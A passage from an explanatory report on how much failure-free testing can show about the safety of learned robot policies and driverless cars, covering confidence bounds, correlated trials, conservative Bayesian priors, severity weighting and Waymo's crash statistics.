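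One possible cause is the software that plans the arm's path, which is separate from the programs. It avoids the table and the robot's own body but ignores the objects on the table, so the arm may hit one bowl on its way to another. Bai and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not tested it.

The study ran entirely in simulation, with no people present, so an abort is only a stand-in for a hazardous event. The abort rates therefore can't go into a safety case for a real robot, but they show that a 96% success rate can come with very different rates of dangerous behaviour.

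### How demonstrations break the bound's assumptions

The formula 1 − α^(1/n) assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the operating conditions, and that the policy stays fixed. If any of these assumptions is false, the true failure rate may be well above the bound it gives.

**Trials that resemble each other.** *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learned policy removed the appendix from live rabbits. A log recorded the position of the cutting jaw while the policy used electric current to seal or cut tissue, and the jaw was closed in all 108 samples. The log took ten samples a second, so consecutive samples are nearly identical, and all 108 came from about 11 seconds of use in three animals. Three is therefore a more realistic number of trials, and it gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance of finding the jaw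 open. Treating the samples as 108 independent trials would give 2.7%.

The tea-serving arm could have the same problem. If it completes 100 hand-overs to the same five residents, and its errors depend mainly on how a resident sits and reaches, the test is closer to five trials than to 100. With five trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 45% instead of 3%.

Developers often retrain a robot's policy between trials, and an earlier version's successes are weak evidence about the current one. Testing many versions and reporting only the best result is also misleading. Suppose a team tests 20 versions in 20 trials each, and every version has a true failure rate of 10%. Any one version has only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 trials, but the chance that at least one version does so is 93%.

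The shoe program with 78 exam successes shows how scores can fall after selection. It succeeded on 42 of 44 layouts (95%) when the researchers chose it over another draft, then on 30 of 36 hidden layouts (83%) and on 78 of 100 in the exam. All three scores belong to the same program, because none of the attempted repairs improved it. Some of the decline may be chance. To keep selection from inflating exam scores, Bai and colleagues drew the exam layouts only after freezing a program and allowed no second attempt.

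Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models in the Mercedes-Benz trial improved greatly during a few weeks of additional training. It is unclear from Infobae's account whether the 96% comes only from the final version.

A developer who decides what to publish after seeing the results can make almost any robot look reliable. A robot that fails one operation in five has about a 99% chance of producing eight successes in a row somewhere in 100 attempts. A video of those eight would look as impressive as the complete SRT-H series, but the 31% bound would not apply to it.

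The choice of task has a similar effect. Google DeepMind reported that the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, had success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for using a dustpan, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Parada told journalists that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks, UA.News reports. The 96% at Mercedes-Benz is a result for one task and doesn't show how often the robot would succeed at another.

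Between trials, people usually put the objects back and return the robot to a good starting position. This helps make the trials independent, but it removes situations that the robot will meet in service. After a failed hand-over in the care home, the next one may start with a wet table and an annoyed resident. In the rabbit experiment, before handing over control, the surgeon placed the instruments and checked that their position was within the range covered by the training demonstrations. The results therefore don't show what the policy would do from a position outside that range.

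Researchers may also leave out trials that failed for technical reasons. Bai and colleagues excluded the 0.9% of runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, which is reasonable for measuring how good a program is. But for a robot in service, a lost connection is one of the operating conditions. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so a safety case for a robot that uses it would need to cover what happens when the connection drops while someone is within the robot's reach.

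SRT-H paused for people to load clips and change tools, as a nurse would do for a surgeon. The robot would have this help in a hospital too, so it does little to weaken the result. The surgeon in the rabbit experiment helped more. He or she told the policy which phase of the operation it was in and stood ready to take over at any moment. The policy completed three of four operations with this help, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 75% on the failure rate of the policy and surgeon together, not the policy alone.

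Human help matters most when it prevents the events a safety case is supposed to count. Suppose the tea-serving arm makes 100 hand-overs, and a carer stops it five times because it is heading for someone's wrist. Nobody is hurt, so the upper bound on the injury rate is 3% with an attentive carer at the stop button. Without the carer, all five stopped hand-overs might have injured someone.

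## How much failure-free testing would establish a very low failure rate?

Performance level d, which many robot safety functions have to meet, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Confirming this by testing, at 95% confidence, takes about three million failure-free hours, or some 340 years on one robot. Tests can confirm less demanding limits, such as one injury in 10,000 hand-overs, within months or a few years. For very low rates, developers have to combine tests with other evidence, and the result depends heavily on how good that evidence is.

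### The arithmetic for rates per hour

If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). That chance falls to 5% when λt is about 3, so the test has to last about 3/λ hours, as the rule of three requires 3/p operations.

| Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running non-stop | 1,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each |
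|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 5 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of level b) | 300,000 | 34 years | 8 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of level d) | 3 million | 340 years | 18 months |
| 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ (ISO 10218, no required structure) | 6.8 million | 770 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of level e) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 15 years |

For the tea-serving arm, a limit of one injury in 10,000 hand-overs requires 30,000 hand-overs without an injury. One arm making 40 a day would need about two years, and six arms would need four months.

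A robot whose failure rate only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing such a test. At half that rate the chance is 22%, and at one-tenth it is 74%. Developers therefore need a robot with a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing.

One observed failure raises the requirement from 3.0 to 4.7 million hours, or 540 years of running one robot. Two failures raise it to 6.3 million and three to 7.8 million. Testers also have to choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan for 3.0 million hours but extend the test to 4.7 million after one failure, a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets a second attempt.

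### Butler and Finelli: the wait for a failure

In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone cannot establish very high reliability in software. Like the calculations above, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* used frequentist statistics, which treat the failure rate as a fixed but unknown number.

The two NASA researchers considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one unit, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

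Developers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement may still need an impractical amount of testing time. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

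Common faults show up early in testing, so the remaining ones are rare and each fix helps less. The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gives an example from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70.

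Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a minute and testers can run it 1,000 times faster, finding the last necessary bug still takes between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program. A system that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it would take only 1.3 years to test. Robot policies process camera images many times a second, and a physical arm cannot hand over cups 1,000 times faster than usual.

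### Littlewood and Strigini: what a failure-free period predicts

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor describes their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution. The assessor starts with a prior distribution and updates it with the test results to get the posterior.

For an assessor with no previous knowledge, they chose a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has

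- a 95% chance of surviving another 53 hours;
- a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours;
- a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000 hours;
- a 0.1% chance of surviving another million hours.

This prior is no more pessimistic than the frequentist method, since both give an upper bound of 3/t₀ on the failure rate. A system at that bound fails once every t₀/3 hours on average, so a failure soon after the test would not be surprising.

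Most assessors know something about a system before testing it, but a short test adds little to that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that needs a 50% chance of surviving a million hours and has completed 1,000 hours of failure-free testing. In one version of the example, the assessor can put the chance at 50% after the test only if they had already put it at 45.8% before, so the test adds just 4.2 percentage points.

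Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and concluded that its basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible on emulators, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment worked properly and whether testers could recognise every failure. They also explained that they had meant that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the level of confidence required. They rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever show a probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand.

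Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the figure for a proposed newer reactor was 10⁻⁹.

### IEC 61508-7 Annex D and its critics

IEC 61508-7 is the part of the general standard for electronic safety systems that describes techniques. Its Annex D offers optional guidance on judging existing software by its record. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the annex's table, which includes these figures for 95% confidence:

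| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Failure-free demands, for functions that people seldom need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 300,000 |

The hours correspond to the lowest failure rate in each range. For SIL 2, 30 million hours would show a rate below 10⁻⁷, which is a tenth of the highest rate that SIL 2 allows.

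Ladkin and Littlewood support statistical testing, but in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) they write that the annex gives "sparse and sometimes misleading information". A book chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, explains that the annex is almost never applicable because the hours count only if the software stays exactly the same, the operating conditions match the intended use, and no failure goes undetected.

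Frequent updates alone would prevent most robot developers from establishing a very low failure rate through failure-free testing. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year collects about 167,000 hours in a month. If the developer retrains the policy monthly and cannot justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions, the lowest upper bound on the failure rate that the fleet's data can support is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

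Daniels and Tudor go further and reject failure rates for most software. The usual formulas assume that every run has the same chance of failing, and Daniels and Tudor give examples where this is false. A program with a 16-bit counter can work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that cannot handle 29 February may run for 35,040 hours before that date arrives. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence that any copy will still work after two hours. The fleet in the first table has a similar weakness, because running each of 1,000 robots for 3,000 hours may not reveal a fault that appears only after 5,000 hours.

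In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), Ladkin replies that these examples break the conditions of the method, so they don't refute it. A tester has to define a trial with a known starting state and a clear outcome, and argue that earlier trials don't affect later ones. Resetting the counter before each trial would meet this condition. The date is an input, and a test that never includes 29 February doesn't cover the operating conditions. But Ladkin agrees that nobody should simply look up a number in Annex D.

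Ladkin's conditions are useful for deciding which robot tests can support a failure rate. Hand-overs nearly meet them if the arm always starts from the same position with its memory cleared. If the arm remembers earlier hand-overs, or its camera lens gets dirtier during the day, the trials affect each other.

### RAND's mileage calculation for self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. Showing a rate at least that low, with 95% confidence, takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

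Measuring the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet far longer, about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Less severe events are easier to study because they are more common. People in the United States reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that the cars match that rate.

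The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet. A reply on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. But a company running 100,000 cars this way is already exposing the public to the risk it wants to measure.

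### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior evidence without assuming more than the evidence supports. Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior distribution, but they may be able to justify one statement about it, such as 90% confidence that a system meets its design target. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

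Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to RAND's example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They wanted 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The calculation has three steps.

The developers aim to build a car 100 times as safe as a human driver. Before any road tests, the assessor holds only a partial belief about the car's safety. The assessor is 90% confident that it meets the target, but assumes nothing about how unsafe it might be if it doesn't.

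The worst prior assigns the 90% to the target death rate, the highest that the 90% covers, and the other 10% to a rate just above the human one. A car with this higher rate does not meet the claim, but it is more likely than any worse car to complete a long test without a death.

**Update on the results.** At the start, the odds are 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target, n miles without a death multiply the odds by e^(n(p − ε)). The required distance is therefore

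n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 69 million miles.

A car at the target rate has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, compared with 47% for a car at the human rate. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds that the car is at the target rate rather than the human rate.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence. The same formula also gives the distance for other starting points:

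| Confidence in the target before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Suppose a robot is allowed at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and is designed to achieve 10⁻⁸. Being 90% confident before testing that it meets the design target would reduce the failure-free testing needed from three million hours to about 750,000. One robot running continuously would still need 86 years, but 1,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year could finish in less than five months.

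However many miles the car drives without a death, the assessor can't use this prior to claim a death rate below the target, because the initial statement contains no information about such rates. A death during the test also greatly increases the miles required. The worst prior then places the assessor's 90% confidence at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence against that rate. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, 1.15 billion would be enough.

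Earlier researchers derived the worst prior separately for each kind of problem. Salako and Muhammad (2025) provide a more general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They treat every prior that fits the assessor's statements as a separate inference problem and derive the worst result in the collection. The solution applies to the chance that software will handle its next m demands correctly, whether or not it failed during testing.

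In one example, the goal is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. The conservative assessor agrees with the uniform prior about how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of three ranges, but assumes nothing about where in each range it lies. The required number of demands depends on where the ranges begin and end:

| Failures during the test | Total demands with a uniform prior | Total demands with the worst prior |
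|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,000 to 47,000 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,000 to 63,000 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 76,000 to 86,000 |

If no failures occur, assuming a uniform prior within the three ranges reduces the testing needed by about 90%, although the assessor may have no evidence for that assumption. With some choices of ranges, a single failure makes the goal unreachable, no matter how many successes follow.

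The figures for the uniform prior come from Littlewood and Wright, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997). After a failure, developers often fix the fault and restart the count at zero, which here would mean another 4,602 demands. Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

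### When tests are correlated

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor has a small doubt about this. Its model has two unknowns, the chance that a test fails and the chance that a test fails if the previous one did. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster and the tests are positively correlated.

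In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor believes there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, or one failure in ten tests.

The assessor in this example has some confidence that the software meets a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per test. Software exactly at that target has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. If the tests are perfectly correlated, a bad system that passes the first will pass the rest. The long run of successes therefore makes it more likely that the tests were correlated, and the assessor's 0.35% doubt about their independence grows to about 1%. The assessor can then no longer be 99% confident of a low failure rate.

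More successes make this worse. Software whose failure rate is exactly at the target has only a 0.005% chance of passing a million independent tests, but if the test results are perfectly correlated, the chance of passing them all is the same however many tests are run. Beyond some point, each further success reduces the assessor's confidence. The same could happen if every test was too easy, or if the testers' equipment could not detect failures.

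Salako and Zhao found two exceptions. If the software is simple enough that it might contain no faults, confidence keeps growing, because fault-free software would pass any number of tests. A few failures can also help if many more successes follow, because the failures rule out perfect correlation and show that the testers can detect a failure.

A learned policy is unlikely to be free of faults, so its developers need good evidence that their tests are independent. For the tea-serving arm, they could vary the residents, rooms, lighting and clothing. They could also stage some dangerous approaches to check that the recording system detects them.

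### Can developers justify the prior?

The table of prior beliefs shows that the number of test miles needed depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs none, so an optimistic assessor could approve an untested car. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior strongly influences the result, and that researchers still need to identify when assessors can justify one.

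A development method's track record could justify confidence in a very low failure rate, but a good record is hard to establish. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would justify 90% confidence. A project counts as a success only if its product achieved the very low failure rate, and confirming that would take millions of hours of service for each product. The next project also has to resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a developer moves to a new kind of policy.

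Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on safety subsystems that are simple and don't use machine learning. This is more plausible because engineers can verify such a subsystem thoroughly and may have failure data for similar ones. For the tea-serving arm, engineers might justify 90% confidence in a protective stop made from a force sensor and a brake, but they have no comparable basis for that confidence in the policy.

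The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach shows how a simple backup channel can reduce the testing needed. Suppose a complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the backup contains any fault. If these are independent, the chance that both channels fail on a demand is at most one in a million. The chapter adds 10⁻⁵ for causes that could disable both, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testers could check the complex channel's failure rate with about 3,000 failure-free demands, whereas confirming the total by testing the whole system, with the same confidence, would take about 270,000. Most of the total comes from the shared causes, which testing either channel alone would not measure.

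### Should a safety case contain a single number?

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities. They argue that some uncertainty about a system always remains, and that without probabilities people cannot settle which development practices lead to fewer accidents. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence before deployment, that is useful to know. A care home manager comparing the tea-serving arm with a human carer would also need an injury rate for each.

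The opponents they describe believe that nobody can calculate the probability of a design fault, and that demanding a figure wastes money and encourages self-deception. Similarly, the aviation software standard DO-178C sets requirements for how developers build and check software but assigns no failure rate to the result, because its committee did not trust the available methods for estimating one.

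Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by pointing to its results. In nearly 30 years, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to DO-178B or its successor but failed to implement its requirements. This record excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. The argument is also statistical, and it became available only after decades of flights. Robot developers can't use this argument for a learned policy, because they have no complete written requirements to check its behaviour against.

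A figure is therefore worth including, but not on its own. Suppose a fleet completes 750,000 hours without a dangerous failure. An assessor who began 90% confident that the fleet met the design target of 10⁻⁸ from the earlier example can now be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. One who began 50% confident can now be 68% confident of this, and one who began 10% confident only 19%. If the safety case reports only "below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence", a reviewer can't tell how much of that confidence came from the test. The safety case should also state the number of failure-free hours, the prior belief and the evidence for that belief, so that a reviewer who disagrees with the prior can repeat the calculation.

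## How do rare but severe failures change the estimate?

A plain failure rate counts a bruise and a death as one event each. A safety case can reflect the difference by grouping harmful events by severity and weighting each group by its harm. Possible deaths then usually account for most of the upper bound on the risk, even if nobody died in testing, because few tests are long enough to rule out a small chance of a death.

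### Weighting failures by severity

The risk of one operation is the sum, over all classes, of each class's rate times its harm:

R = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₖhₖ

Here λ is the number of events per operation in a class, and h is the harm of one such event, measured in the same unit for every class.

Suppose the tea-serving arm makes 10,000 hand-overs, which cause 20 bruises, one fracture and no deaths. The assessor measures harm in fractures, and counts a bruise as a hundredth of a fracture and a death as 1,000 fractures.

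| Injury | Events | Harm of one event | Observed harm | 95% upper bound on events | Harm at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 29 | 0.3 |
| Fracture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Death | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 3,000 |

The observed harm is 1.2 fractures per 10,000 hand-overs. No deaths have occurred, but at the upper bound, deaths contribute 3,000 times as much to the estimated harm as the observed fracture.

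This contribution is proportional to the weight given to a death. It would be 300 if a death counted as 100 fractures, and 30,000 if it counted as 10,000. It would fall below the observed fracture only if a death counted for less than a third of a fracture, so deaths dominate the bound under any reasonable weight. But the size of the total depends mostly on the choice of weight, which is a value judgement that testing the arm cannot settle. If the safety case gives the results for each class separately, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

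The figure of 3,000 depends only on the weight and the number of hand-overs, so it doesn't estimate the harm the arm will do. An arm too weak to hurt anyone would get the same figure. If the true death rate were one in 10 million hand-overs, deaths would add one fracture's worth of harm per 10,000 hand-overs. At one in a billion, they would add a hundredth of that. At either rate, 10,000 hand-overs would almost certainly produce no deaths, so the test can't distinguish between the two rates.

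Developers would need to record 30 million hand-overs without a death to bring the bound for deaths down to the level of the observed fracture, which would take one arm about 2,050 years at 40 hand-overs a day. They therefore need other evidence that deaths are rare, such as a physical limit on the force the arm can exert.

### Do minor injuries predict severe ones?

Suppose an update to the policy reduces bruises per 10,000 hand-overs from 20 to five but raises fractures from one to three. This could happen if the arm now avoids most contacts but moves faster, so the remaining ones are harder. Total injuries fall from 21 to eight, while the weighted harm rises from 1.2 to about 3.1. The statistics would also mislead a reviewer, because the drop in bruises is unlikely to be chance, whereas the rise in fractures easily could be.

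Companies have a similar problem with the total recordable incident rate, a common measure of workplace safety that counts a death and a minor cut equally. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data covering trillions of working hours and found no discernible association between this rate and deaths.

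The opposite view goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents in the 1930s. He concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. If this ratio held for the tea-serving arm, a developer who had counted 600 near misses could expect two major injuries, and halving the near misses would halve the major injuries.

Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. Critics also argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, and studies of this have had conflicting results. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used data from 27,446 American mines to test whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each odds ratio below is the factor by which one more incident multiplied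 the odds of a death.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after controlling for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

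Every kind of incident predicted deaths when considered alone, partly because large mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. Once the analysis included the controls, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but disabling injuries and events without injury still had some predictive value. The events without injury included roof falls, explosions and hoist failures. These could have killed someone, which may explain why they were more informative than injuries that kept a miner off work for a few days.

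Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, recommend measuring how well companies control the hazards that can kill. At 31 utility and construction organisations, they recorded what share of hazards above 1,500 joules had a safeguard aimed directly at the energy source. Organisations with a higher share had lower rates of serious injury and death.

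The energy threshold is far too high for most robot arms. A Class I robot at its limits of 10 kg and 250 mm/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, and an arm can also injure someone by squeezing slowly. But developers could apply the same principle with limits on force and pressure that suit frail people. They would then count a fast swing that just misses a wrist as a warning of a fracture, but not a gentle brush against a sleeve.

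### Waymo's crash record

The best-documented embodied AI in large-scale service is the driverless taxi of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, relative to humans |
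|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | 20% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | 22% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | 13% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the upper bounds treat the human rates as exact. The data show that Waymo's rate is well below the benchmark in all three classes. They measure the rate of serious crashes much less precisely, because three crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human rate.

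Serious crashes can be too rare in a single city to show whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

Fixed ratios between severity classes fail here too. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones. Waymo had three, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1% if the ratio held. One possible reason for the difference is that Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but by only 48% in rear-end collisions, which are often milder. For another robot, a borrowed ratio could just as easily understate the severe injuries.

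Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that this is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But two fatal crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.15 to 4.5 times that average.

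The comparison also counts miles differently. If two human-driven cars collide and someone dies, the national average includes the miles of both cars, but the figure for Waymo includes only its own miles. This makes human drivers look safer relative to Waymo.

The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the only death in federal reports on Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist. Waymo's total therefore apparently stayed at two fatal crashes while its mileage roughly doubled. That would be about one fatal crash per 130 million miles, so Raifman's calculation would now favour Waymo.

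If there were no further fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 500 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below one per 80 million miles. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those categories. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues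 (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal after 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

Zipper's article collects the main objections. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark partly answers this objection, but then the results don't apply to freeways. Koopman observes that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half of their miles in California, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

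Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that the crash figures omit how much help the cars get from remote staff. The crash rate therefore measures the cars and their remote helpers together, just as the rabbit experiment measured the policy and the surgeon together. Koopman also wants companies to restart their mileage count after each major software update. Waymo combines the miles from all versions because each version alone has too few.

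Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he had not seen an unbiased analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the crash data are public, so outside researchers could do one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did one in July. It removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a typical driver to report, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate 68% below human drivers' for all such crashes and 81% below for injury crashes. Waymo's own figure for the reduction in injury crashes is almost the same.

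No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for the rest of the industry. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, but it can't show which cars crash more often.

The choice of human driver matters as well, since the average includes people who are drunk or tired. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans used New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers as the benchmark. The report compared three serious Waymo crashes with 16 by the city's for-hire vehicles and concluded that Waymo's rate was 1.5 times as high, according to Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The researchers later retracted this analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Even with perfect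 data, three crashes would have been compatible with a ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. The current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record encouraging but asks for more miles of driving and a comparison with professional drivers.

### Estimating events that nobody has seen

Few robots will come close to Waymo's mileage before a safety case is due. Developers can instead try to estimate the rate of severe events from milder ones, by counting near misses or extrapolating from a measured quantity such as contact force.

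A near-miss measure needs a precise definition. For the tea-serving arm, the measure could be the number of times the gripper passes within 2 cm of a wrist at more than 250 mm/s. Suppose this happens 50 times in 10,000 hand-overs, and one such pass in 100 would break a wrist if the resident moved slightly. The expected rate is then one fracture in 20,000 hand-overs. Fifty events are enough to measure the near-miss rate to within about 30%, but the fracture rate can be estimated only very roughly from a single observed fracture.

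The result depends on the assumption that one near miss in 100 leads to a fracture and that this share stays constant. If a new policy halves the number of near misses but makes each one three times as likely to cause a fracture, the fracture rate rises by half.

Some accidents also happen without earlier near misses, so counting near misses cannot predict them. Zipper describes how, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi then drove 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian. Counting near misses could not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only once somebody was under the car.

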